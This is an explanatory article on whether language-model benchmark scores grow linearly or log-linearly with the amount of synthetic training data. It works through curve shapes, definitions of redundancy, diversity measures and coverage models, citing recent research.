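# Does benchmark performance grow linearly or logarithmically with synthetic training data, and how can one tell?

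## What do "linear" and "exponential" mean when a score is plotted against data?

Synthetic data is training material produced by an AI model or a computer program, called the generator, rather than by people. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use it routinely, and Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) call it standard in *When Does Generating More Help?*. A generator can run for as long as someone pays for the computing, so developers have to choose how much data to make, and they want to know how much a larger amount would help. To find out, they usually plot the number of synthetic examples on the horizontal axis and the trained model's test score on the vertical axis. They call some of these curves linear, meaning that equal batches of data bring equal gains. They call others exponential, meaning that each equal gain requires multiplying the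 amount of data by the same factor. One conjecture is that the difference comes from redundancy, because careless generation repeats what the dataset already contains. Testing this conjecture requires careful wording because "exponential" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature.

### From a seed problem to a score

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,800 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, all written by people. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, 72 in total. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K problems as seeds, showing one to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and asking for a similar problem. Their instructions included an example that turns the clips problem into one about chewing gum, in which Ryan sells 8 packs in September and twice as many in October, 24 in total. A second model, GPT-5.2,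 wrote a step-by-step solution to each new problem. If the answer wasn't a positive whole number, a third model changed the numbers in the problem until it was.

An ordinary program can generate the data instead of a language model. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 programs that produce problems in algebra, logic, games and other fields, along with programs that check the answers.

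The finished pairs of question and solution are then used for fine-tuning, which is further training of a model already trained on a large body of general text. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the worked solution becomes more probable after the question. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines the quantity to maximise as the sum of log P(solution | question) over every pair in the dataset. Training on the question about Ryan's gum makes "8 × 2 = 16" a little more probable after that question and, if all goes well, makes the corresponding step more probable in problems outside the training data.

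A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, used to check whether training went well. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, with two passes over the synthetic problems, then scored it on the roughly 1,300 problems in the GSM8K test set.

One such run gives one point on the graph, so researchers repeat the training with different amounts of data to get a curve. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens of text about a set of books and articles totaling 1.3 million tokens. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on random subsets of that text of different sizes, then tested each copy on multiple-choice questions about the original books and articles. Accuracy was 39.5% with no synthetic text and 56.2%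 with all of it.

Studies differ in whether the horizontal axis shows examples, tokens, responses per question, or compute. The first three rise together as long as examples stay about the same length and the set of questions is fixed. Compute can rise without any new data, because a developer can train on the same data again.

### Five shapes

S is the score and n is the amount of data. The other letters are constants that a researcher estimates from the measured points.

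Linear growth means S = a + b·n, so each additional batch of the same size raises the score by the same number of points. Because the score cannot exceed 100%, growth can be linear only over part of the curve.

In log-linear growth, S = a + b·log n, so multiplying the data by a given factor always adds the same number of points to the score. The gain from one more example is proportional to 1/n, so the millionth example adds about a hundredth as much as the ten-thousandth. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found this kind of trend among models from 2023 and 2024, with training compute in place of data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 arithmetic operations. This formula also gives scores above 100% if n is large enough.

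The remaining shapes have a ceiling, P_max, that the score approaches but never passes. In a power-law approach, S = P_max − A·n^(−α), the gap to the ceiling shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the data grows by a fixed factor. A larger exponent α means the gap shrinks faster. Doubling the data halves the gap when α = 1 but removes about 13% of it when α = 0.2. Guo and colleagues fit this form to models that learn from a fixed set of seed questions, with n as the number of generated responses per question.

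An exponential approach, S = P_max·(1 − e^(−n/K)), closes the gap to P_max much faster, because every additional K examples remove about 63% of what remains. While n is far below K, the curve is almost a straight line. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) uses the same expression to describe how repeated passes over the same text lose their value.

The S-curve is S = P_max·n^k/(n^k + c^k). Typically, the score climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and it reaches half its ceiling, P_max, at n = c. The constant k sets the steepness. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses the form 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B), which is the same fraction with top and bottom divided by n^k. It plots scores against compute, and in its experiments more compute means more passes over the same problems, so the results are not direct evidence about fresh data.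 When k = 1, the slow start disappears. The fraction becomes n/(n + c), which is close to the straight line n/c when n is small. At n = c/10, the curve is only 9% below that line.

The same curve can fit several of these descriptions at different stages. Yang and colleagues model their scores as a mixture of many exponential approaches to a limit, some fast and some slow, and show that the mixture grows linearly at first, then roughly log-linearly, then levels off. They add that using a logarithm to describe the middle stage is partly a choice, because other steadily flattening functions meet the same mathematical conditions.

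An S-curve can also look log-linear over part of its range. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, replace the S-curve with its first-order approximation for runs that stop well short of the ceiling, which gives a constant gain per tenfold increase in compute. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both S-curve and log-linear formulas to models in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct attempts. The fits were "often nearly indistinguishable" over the range they used. When they extended training to almost twice the compute, one run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast and the other bent towards a ceiling. A report that a curve "is log-linear" is therefore best read as a claim about the measured range.

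### Exponential cost and exponential improvement

Log-linear growth is called "exponential" because the data needed is an exponential function of the score wanted. If S = a + b·log n, with natural logarithms, then n = e^((S − a)/b).

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) use "exponential" in this sense in the title of their paper, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They examined 34 models that connect images with text, and counted how often each of 4,029 concepts, such as a kind of fish, occurred in the training data. Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its count, which they described as needing "exponentially more data to achieve linear improvements". Their graphs compare common concepts with rare ones inside the same model, which is quite different from tracking one model's overall score as its dataset grows, though the formula is the same.

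The philosopher Toby Ord made the same inversion for computing power in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). OpenAI had published a chart in which its o1 model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis. Ord pointed out that the line showed severely diminishing returns, because steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute. He distinguished this from the older scaling laws for loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), which are power laws. If accuracy means the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, which is extremely steep but still slower than exponential growth.

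Elsewhere in the literature, "exponential scaling" describes a desirable result. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked whether discarding redundant examples could make error fall exponentially as data grows, roughly as E = E_0·e^(−n/K). On such a curve, each halving of the error takes about 0.69·K more examples, however low the error already is. Under ordinary power-law scaling, they note, going from 3% error to 2% might take ten times as much data, whereas under exponential scaling a few well-chosen examples would be enough. In their theory, error falls exponentially only if the developer discards a growing share of the pool as the pool gets larger. Here n is the number of examples kept, so someone still has to collect the ones that are discarded. In experiments with image classifiers, they found signs of the predicted pattern.

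So "exponential" describes the growth in data needed for each further gain in one usage, and the decline in errors in the other. Neither matches everyday speech, in which exponential growth would mean a score that climbs faster and faster, which a percentage cannot do for long. The term "log-linear" avoids the ambiguity.

### Two points, five forecasts

Suppose a model scores 20% after training on 10,000 synthetic examples and 30% after 20,000. If the growth is linear, every additional 10,000 examples adds 10 points, so gaining the remaining 70 points takes another 70,000 examples, and the score reaches 100% at 90,000. If the growth is log-linear, every doubling of the data adds 10 points, so gaining the remaining 70 points takes seven doublings. That is 20,000 × 2^7, or 2.56 million examples, about 28 times as many as in the linear case.

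The other three shapes also pass through both points if their ceiling is 100%. The exponential approach must then start from 8.6% instead of zero, which is reasonable for a model that can already solve some problems. These three shapes never quite reach 100%, so 90% is a fairer target.

| Shape | Score at 40,000 examples | Examples needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50.0% | 80,000 |
| Exponential approach | 46.4% | about 166,000 |
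| S-curve | 42.4% | about 1 million |
| Log-linear | 40.0% | 1.28 million |
| Power-law approach | 38.8% | about 490 million |

The last two rows differ by little more than a point at 40,000 examples but by a factor of about 380 at the target, so a forecast depends heavily on the choice of shape. Measuring between the original points would hardly help. At 15,000 examples, the linear reading gives 25.0% and the log-linear one 25.8%. That 0.8-point gap is smaller than the standard error from the sampling of questions alone, which is about 1.2 points for a score at that level on a test the size of GSM8K.

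Real results often take the same form. In *AgentMath* (2025), training on 300,000 synthetic solutions that use software tools, instead of 2,000, raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 27.2% to 78.4%. Those endpoints fit both a linear gain of 0.17 points per thousand examples and a log-linear gain of 7.1 points per doubling. A measurement in between would help distinguish the two, because at 20,000 examples the linear fit predicts about 30% and the log-linear fit about 51%.

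### What the axes do

Equal distances stand for equal amounts of data on an ordinary axis, but for equal factors on a logarithmic one, so 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. In the example above, the log-linear scores of 20, 30, 40 and 50 form a straight line on that axis, while the linear scores of 20, 30, 50 and 90 curve upwards as if growth were accelerating. On an ordinary axis, the linear scores form a straight line and the log-linear ones flatten out. Guo and colleagues warn that, in their own graphs, a steady climb on a logarithmic axis means each additional response adds less.

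Some graphs make both axes logarithmic, which turns a pure power law into a straight line. Ord discusses a well-known set of these from OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws, in which the loss appears to fall steadily. On the graph for compute, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. The axes had been cropped so that each line ran from corner to corner, so a line's steepness on the page does not show how quickly the loss falls.

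The shapes with a ceiling can also be plotted as straight lines. The power-law approach gives a straight line when the gap P_max − S is plotted against n with both axes logarithmic. The exponential approach does so when the same gap is on a logarithmic vertical axis and n is on an ordinary horizontal one. The S-curve does so when the ratio S/(P_max − S) is plotted against n, again with both axes logarithmic. Each plot needs a value for the ceiling, P_max, which is seldom known while scores are still rising, and a wrong guess will make the line bend even if the data follow the assumed shape.

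## What makes a synthetic example redundant?

A synthetic example is redundant when it teaches the model little that it hasn't already learned from the rest of its training. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, describes redundancy as near-duplicate or highly similar examples. This is the usual view, but it covers only part of the problem. Two arithmetic exercises can train the same step even if they share almost no words. Repeating an identical exercise can also help a model that learned little from it the first time.

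### Copies, near copies, rewordings and mastered skills

Exact copies are the easiest redundant examples to find. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, examined a corpus that a system of language models produced by extracting questions, risks, medications and other items from 167,034 patient histories. Only 10.9% of its 2.51 billion tokens were unique text. Most of the repetition came from software that pasted the patient's history into each extracted item, but 64% of the free text the models wrote also duplicated their earlier output. Programs that fill in templates also produce duplicates. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), 50,000 lines of training prompts for an image generator contain 33,199 different prompts. Only about 170 of those concern counting, because the counting template allows few combinations.

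Near copies differ in a word or a number, as when Natalia sells clips to 50 friends instead of 48. They added little redundancy to the medical data. In a sample of 76,400 generated strings, 57.8% were unique under exact matching, and 56.3% were unique under a looser test that also counted strings with more than 85% overlap as duplicates. Those strings were mostly formulaic, so a generator of stories or word problems might well produce a larger share of near copies.

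Rewordings give the same content in new words. "Natalia's May sales were half of the 48 clips she sold in April" and its French translation both restate part of the original problem.

The remaining kind of redundant example has new content but exercises a skill the model already has. The problem about Ryan's chewing gum has a new character, new goods and new numbers, but a model that can reliably double a number and add the result will learn almost no arithmetic from it.

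The redundant examples that matter most for benchmark scores are those that practise skills the model has already mastered. Benchmark questions are supposed to be new to the model, so its score rises when it gains a skill or fact that it lacked. Filters that remove copies and rewordings leave examples of mastered skills in place, and their share grows as training succeeds. The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where the model tries each problem several times and learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts. If every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Composition-RL* (2026), the model came to solve more and more of its 12,000 training problems on every attempt, until only about 3,000 still provided a signal. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that roughly 88% of a large collection of mathematics problems provided no signal for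 gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, though that figure includes problems that were too hard for the model to solve at all. Training on about 862 problems that the model had solved on some attempts but not others gave higher average accuracy than training on a sample of the whole collection about ten times as large. Easy problems can still be useful in fine-tuning on worked solutions, since they can nudge the model towards a clearer solution.

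This kind of redundancy depends on what the model can do, so a developer has to find it by testing the model on the problems, not by comparing texts. The results soon go out of date. In *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), a large fraction of problems moved between high, low and zero usefulness between steps 500 and 1,000 of one training run.

### Redundant relative to what?

Calling an example redundant therefore says little unless one also specifies the rest of the dataset, the model and the benchmark.

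Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, tested how the rest of the dataset affects a synthetic text's value. They assembled groups of texts with nearly the same average value when scored individually, then measured how much training on each whole group changed the model's loss on a small reference set. This joint value varied far more between groups than the individual scores had suggested. Two texts that teach the same thing can each look valuable alone but together be worth little more than either one.

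The advantage of selecting groups by joint value also depended on the benchmark. On tests that required a written answer, a 400-million-parameter model trained on groups with high joint value improved by 16.9% relative to its starting point, compared with 6.3% for groups chosen by individual scores and 4.7% for random ones. On multiple-choice tests, all three methods produced gains between 3.8% and 4.8%, so a developer who used only those tests would have missed the difference. The size of the effect is uncertain because most of the 16.9% came from one reading test, SQuAD, and the lead over random selection shrank to about two percentage points when the groups were twice as large.

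Even exact copies can be useful. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3 on long worked solutions. With the same number of training updates, 128 passes over 400 solutions beat one pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points on three difficult benchmarks. Part of the reason is that the models finished only 24% of their answers after a single pass, compared with about 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. The benefit of repetition levelled off around the point where the model had memorised the solutions, so copies become redundant at about that point, which can take many passes to reach.

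### Why larger models meet more duplicates

In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied how redundancy depends on the model. They altered 1,000 educational web pages, for instance by capitalising every other letter or translating them into Chinese, French or German. For each version they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would change the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients for a page and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English pages. In more capable models, they were consistently more alike. The more capable the model, then, the closer a translation comes to being a repeat of the original page.

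They turn this into a formula for the effective size of a dataset. Suppose n documents express K equally common meanings, and ρ is the similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Then the documents are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ·(n − 1)/K)

independent ones. Ten million documents that express a million meanings are worth 5 million if ρ is 0.1, but only 1.7 million if ρ is 0.5. More documents with the same meanings cannot raise the total above K/ρ, which is 10 million in the one case and 2 million in the other. The formula rests on simplifying assumptions, including that documents with different meanings have nothing in common.

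To see the effect on training, Kazdan and colleagues built pools of between 100,000 and 100 million different documents. They sampled training text from each pool at random with replacement, so documents could repeat. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on these samples and compared each with a model trained with the same compute on text with almost no repeats. Repetition did little harm to small models, even with small pools, but the penalty rose rapidly with scale. A developer who tested a pool on small models would have concluded that it was large enough and forecast too low a loss for a large model. A correction that grows with compute and shrinks with pool size brought the forecasts to within about 0.8% of the measured losses on average.

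This experiment has three limitations. First, the larger models trained on proportionally more text, so the largest trained on each document in a given pool about ten times as often as the smallest, which would raise the penalty regardless of the model's abilities. Second, the experiment measured loss, not benchmark scores. Third, the repeats were exact copies, which produce identical gradients in a model of any size. Kazdan and colleagues used copies because they could not afford to train models large enough to recognise rewordings. The claim that rewordings hurt strong models more therefore rests on the gradient measurements, and nobody has yet confirmed it with a large training run.

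Kazdan and colleagues' last measurement covers synthetic text directly. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They embedded about 190 million web pages, took samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and recorded how similar each page was to its nearest neighbour. Nearest neighbours get closer as any collection grows, and at first the remaining gap shrank as a power law. Somewhere between one million and ten million pages, it began to shrink much faster. In Recycling-the-Web, a corpus of 44 million synthetic documents, this faster shrinking began at about a tenth of the size. This is good evidence that one large synthetic corpus runs short of new meanings earlier than the web does, though other generators may behave differently, and a model may still learn different things from close neighbours.

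### What the common measures miss

Developers rarely compute gradients for every example, so they rely on measures that take less compute. Self-BLEU counts the short word sequences that each text shares with the others in the dataset, and a lower value means more variety. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) uses it, among other measures, to show that giving the generator a persona makes its comments more varied. Self-BLEU detects copies and near copies, but it misses the redundancy in translations and in the chewing-gum problem.

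Another text-based measure, the compression ratio, records how much a program such as gzip can shrink the dataset. It misses the same things, and greater variety by this measure can even predict less useful data. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, trained more than 200 models and fitted a formula for how many "effective" tokens a text is worth. More variety, as measured by compression, lowered the estimate. Synthetic paraphrases were the least varied texts in their data, so the result may reflect some other advantage of paraphrases, such as cleaner writing. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), adding a text-diversity term to two quality scores gave a correlation of at most 0.49 with the trained model's performance.

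Embeddings can catch rewordings. *STELLAR-E* (2026) describes a procedure in which the developer discards any example whose nearest neighbour is closer than a chosen threshold. The threshold should remove repeats without removing useful variants, but the embeddings do not indicate where to set it. Tests of diversity measures tend to assume that similar examples are redundant. *PLDiv* (2026), for example, keeps a dataset at 400 instructions while replacing a growing share of them with close neighbours of the rest, then checks whether each diversity measure falls. This shows whether a measure detects similarity, but not whether the similar examples were useless.

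Embeddings also struggle to capture the structure of a problem. Wang and colleagues built seven sets of synthetic problems from between 0.1% and 10% of the GSM8K training problems, and standard clustering methods found no distinct groups in the embeddings. Comparing each dataset with a reference set worked much better. The researchers made one synthetic problem from every GSM8K training problem, then measured how evenly each dataset spread over that collection. This score had a correlation of 0.973 with test accuracy. The trial was favourable, with only seven datasets that differed by design in their number of seed problems, and the method needs a reference set that already represents what the benchmark tests. But the score does measure coverage, which a dataset's internal spread does not. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) found that real datasets were sometimes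 more spread out than synthetic ones in embedding space, yet almost always covered fewer of the subject's listed topics.

*On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (Chen, Waheed and colleagues, 2024) made an earlier proposal, which was to have a language model group ten random texts at a time, using criteria it had drawn up from samples of the same dataset. The cluster score is the number of clusters divided by the number of texts per cluster, averaged over 5,000 rounds. Ten texts in five pairs score 2.5, and ten texts in two groups of five score 0.4.

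Chen and colleagues then trained models of 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 34 billion tokens of real text plus various synthetic datasets. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose with the cluster score at both sizes, and more steeply for the larger model. Datasets about 300,000 topics generally scored higher than datasets about 100,000. Word-sequence and compression measures barely differed between the two groups, and ordinary clustering of embeddings ranked them in the reverse order. When they raised the number of texts per topic from 10 to 30, the cluster score and accuracy both rose and then levelled off or fell.

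The comparison by topics doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. Every dataset received the same weight in training, so the smallest, with 0.58 billion tokens, went through nearly eight passes while the largest went through one, and the less varied datasets were also the more repeated ones. The score can also miss heavy duplication. If a million texts consisted of 10,000 originals with 100 copies of each, a batch of ten would contain a matching pair less than 0.5% of the time, and the score would hardly change. It can distinguish a narrow dataset from a broad one, but it would not detect that a generator is gradually producing fewer new texts.

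### A working definition

For a given model and benchmark, a dataset is non-redundant to the extent that its examples supply facts or steps that the benchmark requires, that the model cannot yet produce reliably, and that the other examples do not already teach well enough. Judging this requires evidence other than the curve of scores against dataset size. If "non-redundant" only meant that every additional batch raises the score, redundancy could not explain why curves flatten.

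To check whether a group of related examples is redundant, a developer can test the model on separate questions about each fact or step, once before training and once after training on the dataset without that group. If the model answers correctly after training without the group, the group was redundant. Removing the whole group matters because, when a dataset contains two copies of an essential example, removing only one changes nothing. Each check requires a training run, so it is practical only for a sample of groups.

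Redundancy is hard to judge when a dataset contains many solutions to one problem. A hundred solutions to Natalia's problem are one item if the developer counts problems and a hundred if the developer counts texts. Under the definition, only those containing a step the model lacks matter. One solution might add 48 and 24, and another might multiply 48 by one and a half, but there are few other sensible methods. A competition problem may have more. Solutions can also teach habits such as checking a result or finishing an answer. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained a model on solutions with wrong final answers, it did about as well as with correct ones, so it was learning something besides the answers. Extra solutions remain useful until the model has learned both the methods and the habits.

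Rewording one fact in many styles can still produce useful examples. Yang and colleagues raised accuracy with a large amount of synthetic text about a small set of books and articles, and Chen and colleagues got better models by varying the style and the intended reader. A model trained on a fact in one form often cannot use it in another, so a textbook passage, a blog post and a how-to guide about the same fact can all be useful. All three are redundant if the model can already answer questions about the fact however they are phrased.

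## Why would random generation flatten the curve, and what would keep it straight?

Once a model has learned a fact or step, more examples of it add little, so the curve of scores should depend on how soon the generator starts to repeat itself. The simplest way to work this out is a coverage model, in which a benchmark has one question for each item on a list, and each item is a single fact or step. Each synthetic example contains one item, and the trained model answers a question correctly if its item appeared at least once in the training data. The score is then the share of items that the dataset covers.

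For random generation, let q_i be the probability that one draw from the generator contains item i. The draw misses the item with probability 1 − q_i, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q_i)^n. For a list of m items, the expected score is therefore

S(n) = (1/m) · Σ [1 − (1 − q_i)^n],

where the sum runs over the whole list. An item with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of still being absent after 1,000 draws and a 14% chance after 2,000.

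Guo and colleagues start from a version of this expression that can weight some items more than others. They show that each draw adds, on average, no more than the one before, because a draw helps only if it contains an uncovered item, and fewer of those remain as draws accumulate. So in this model random generation flattens the curve whatever the probabilities are, but how it flattens depends heavily on them.

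### Equal chances do not give a logarithm

A dataset drawn at random from 10,000 equally likely items covers 9.5% of them after 1,000 draws, since few draws have repeated an earlier one. It covers 63% after 10,000 draws and 86% after 20,000. A developer who works through the same items in order covers 10% with 1,000 examples and 100% with 10,000.

Repetition alone cannot explain log-linear growth, even though the result above looks like support for the conjecture about redundancy. The random curve is not log-linear. Going from 1,000 draws to 2,000 adds 8.6 points, from 10,000 to 20,000 adds 23, and from 40,000 to 80,000 adds less than 2. The curve is an exponential approach to a ceiling, with K equal to the number of items. Random drawing also needs fairly little extra data, reaching 99% after about 46,000 draws, less than five times the length of the list, whereas log-linear growth would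 require a fixed multiple of the data for every further gain.

### Rare items make the difference

A real generator is unlikely to produce every item equally often. A language model asked for word problems might write about shopping far more often than about tides. Suppose the items' probabilities range from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100 million, and each of the six tenfold bands in that range (1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and so on) contains the same number of items.

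After n draws, items much more common than 1 in n have almost certainly appeared, and items much rarer than that almost certainly have not. Making ten times as many draws moves this boundary down one band. Each band holds a sixth of the items, so every tenfold increase in draws adds about 17 points, which makes the curve log-linear.

Suppose instead that the bands shrink, each holding 63% as many items as the more common band above it. A tenfold increase in draws still uncovers roughly one more band, so the number of items not yet drawn falls by about 37% each time. Coverage therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 0.2.

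| Random draws | Equal chances, 10,000 items | Equal bands | Shrinking bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 21% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 38% | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 54% | 77% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 71% | 85% |

Rare items greatly increase the number of examples that random drawing needs. If each draw contains exactly one item, the probabilities in the equal-bands example imply a list of about 1,380 items. A developer who had the list could cover it with about 1,380 examples, whereas random drawing takes about 100 million to cover 98% of it.

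How the benchmark weights items matters as much as what the generator tends to produce. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) studied a simple learner that stores every item it has seen and fails only on new ones. He drew the test items from the same distribution as the training items, so common items counted for more. He assumed this distribution followed Zipf's law, a pattern found in word frequencies, in which the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/i^(1+a). The error then falls as n^(−a/(1+a)), a power law, and a = 0.25 gives the exponent of 0.2 in the shrinking-bands example. Guo and colleagues derive their power-law formula from an equivalent assumption about rare items, and note that if frequencies were nearly equal, performance would approach its limit exponentially instead.

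If every item has the same weight, the same Zipf frequencies produce quite a different curve. Most of the weight then falls on rare items, and with a = 0.25 coverage grows roughly as n^0.8 until uncovered items start to run out. Doubling the data multiplies the score by about 1.7, which is closer to linear growth than to logarithmic. Growth under random generation could therefore look almost linear for a long time if the benchmark consisted mainly of rare items.

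The equal-bands example changes just as much in the other direction. If items appear on the test as often as the generator produces them, the gap to 100% is about 100/n, so the score is 90% after 1,000 draws and 99% after 10,000. If the test weights all items equally, the same model scores 21% and 38%. Hutter derives this 1/n rule for probabilities that fall by a constant factor from each item to the next, which is effectively the equal-bands case.

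Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, survey results on how many distinct items turn up in random draws from an endless supply. The expected number never stops growing, but it always grows more slowly than the number of draws. Beyond that, they write, its growth "can be fairly arbitrary". A log-linear curve therefore requires both repetition and unequal item frequencies, with about the same share of the benchmark's weight in each tenfold band of frequency. Over only one or two tenfold increases in data, many other distributions would give a similar curve.

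### Coverage inside a real model

Items are an abstraction, and nobody has a complete list of the skills a benchmark needs. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) comes close to counting items directly in one case, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. A language model selected the safety-relevant features from written descriptions. A dataset covers a feature if at least one example in the dataset activates it.

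Sampling from an existing collection of safety prompts raised coverage only gradually, and more slowly once only rare features remained. Random synthesis of safety-related prompts also left a substantial share of features uncovered. With the same number of examples, a generator given a description of each target feature reached 99.74% coverage. The coverage model predicts this pattern when features occur with unequal frequency. However, part of the result follows from the method, because the pipeline kept a targeted example only if it activated the right feature.

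Activating a feature is also not the same as learning from it, but in one experiment better feature coverage did improve the model's behaviour. Qwen3-8B reached 71.75% accuracy when trained on 8,000 ordinary safety examples and 78.75% when trained on 120,000. Training it on 4,000 ordinary examples and 4,000 targeted ones brought it close to the higher figure. The model had already learned the concepts underlying this skill in earlier training, so the result may not hold for skills whose concepts are new to it.

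### How a graph of facts produces unequal frequencies

Rare items can arise even when the generator's instructions give every topic an equal chance. *Synthetic continued pretraining* shows how with a mathematical model of EntiGraph, the method Yang and colleagues used to generate their synthetic text. EntiGraph lists the people, places, objects and concepts in a document, then prompts GPT-4 to discuss how particular pairs or triples are related.

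The mathematical model has V such entities. The source text states a direct relation from one entity to another with probability p = λ/V, where λ > 1, so each entity has about λ direct relations. The trained model can reproduce every relation spelled out in its training text but cannot infer any others. At each step, the generator picks an ordered pair of entities at random and looks for the shortest chain of stated relations from the first to the second. If a chain exists, the new text spells out how the first entity relates to every other entity along it. For example, if a book states that Anna employs Ben and that Ben owes money to Carl, a text about Anna and Carl adds the link between them, which the book never states. If there is no chain, the step adds nothing. The score is the share of all ordered pairs whose relation the trained model can reproduce.

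Every pair has the same chance of being picked, yet some links turn up far more often than others. If Ben lies on the way from Anna to 50 other characters, a text about Anna and any of those characters repeats the link between Anna and Ben. Let k be the number of chains from one entity that pass through or end at another. Each step then covers that link with probability a_k = k/(V(V − 1)), and t steps all miss it with probability (1 − a_k)^t, as in the coverage model. Adding up the links gives

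score ≈ p + C·[1 − Σ μ(k)·(1 − a_k)^t],

where C is the share of pairs that some chain connects and μ(k) is the share of those pairs with a given k. This is a mixture of exponential approaches, one for each value of k.

Yang and colleagues prove that, when V is large, the score lies between two ordinary exponential curves that approach the same ceiling. The score would follow the slower curve if each connected pair were covered only by its own chain (k = 1). It would follow the faster curve if every connected pair had the average frequency, which is higher by a factor of at most about log V/log λ, the typical length of a chain. The ceiling comes from C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)). In their simulation, with V = 100 and λ = 3, chains connect about 88% of pairs and the factor is about 4. The model can never learn the other 12% from the generated data, because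 nothing in the source implies them.

Between those bounds the mixture passes through its linear, roughly log-linear and flat phases. They call the logarithm in the middle phase "not necessarily canonical", and the bound behind it is even weaker than that suggests. It guarantees only that the score stays within constant multiples of log t between two fixed times, and even a straight line does that over a fixed stretch. The mathematics establishes a mixture of exponentials, while the logarithm comes from the measured scores, which did rise log-linearly.

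To fit those scores, the researchers kept three terms of the mixture. With x in millions of synthetic tokens, accuracy in per cent is

64.5 − 13.8·(0.9989)^x − 8.5·(0.8961)^x − 3.9·(0.0546)^x.

In the coverage model, this describes three groups of links. The most common group has a characteristic scale of about 0.3 million tokens, the middle one about 9 million, and the rarest about 900 million. At 455 million tokens, the largest amount tested, the model had gained less than half of the 13.8 points attributed to the rarest group. The formula's ceiling is 64.5%, about 8 points above the best measured score. But the curve has seven adjustable numbers, and the rarest group's scale is twice the size of the dataset, so this ceiling is only a rough estimate.

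### What deliberate diversity has to achieve

In the coverage model, a developer who covers the list in order gets a straight line if the examples do not repeat, the items carry equal weight on the benchmark, one exposure is enough to learn an item, and the most valuable items do not come first. Some of these conditions matter much more than others.

A developer doesn't have to avoid repeats altogether. If half of the examples in every batch are repeats, growth is half as fast but still linear. The curve bends when the share of repeats rises as the dataset grows, so the developer needs a steady supply of new items.

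One way to keep the curve straight is to generate at random and discard any example whose item is already in the dataset. The score then rises linearly with the number of examples kept, but not with the number generated. In the list of 10,000 equally likely items, finding the first 5,000 takes about 6,900 draws and finding the last 1,000 takes about 75,000. The number of draws grows much faster with equal bands, where each further sixth of the list takes ten times as many as the one before. With filtering, the model doesn't train on the repeats, but they still have to be generated, and a graph that shows only the kept examples leaves them out. Steering the generator towards a named item, as *Qwen-Scope* does, avoids most of this extra work, but someone must first know which items to name.

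The items don't need equal weights for the curve to stay straight, either. Suppose half of them are worth three times as much as the others. If the developer works through the list in an order unrelated to value, the expected score still rises in a straight line, with some extra noise. If the valuable half comes first, the first 5,000 examples bring the score to 75% and the next 5,000 add only 25 points. This curve flattens without any repeated items, but it stays above the straight line until the end, so a developer should usually prefer it. A flattening curve is therefore weak evidence of careless generation, since a sensible plan that starts with the most useful topics also produces one.

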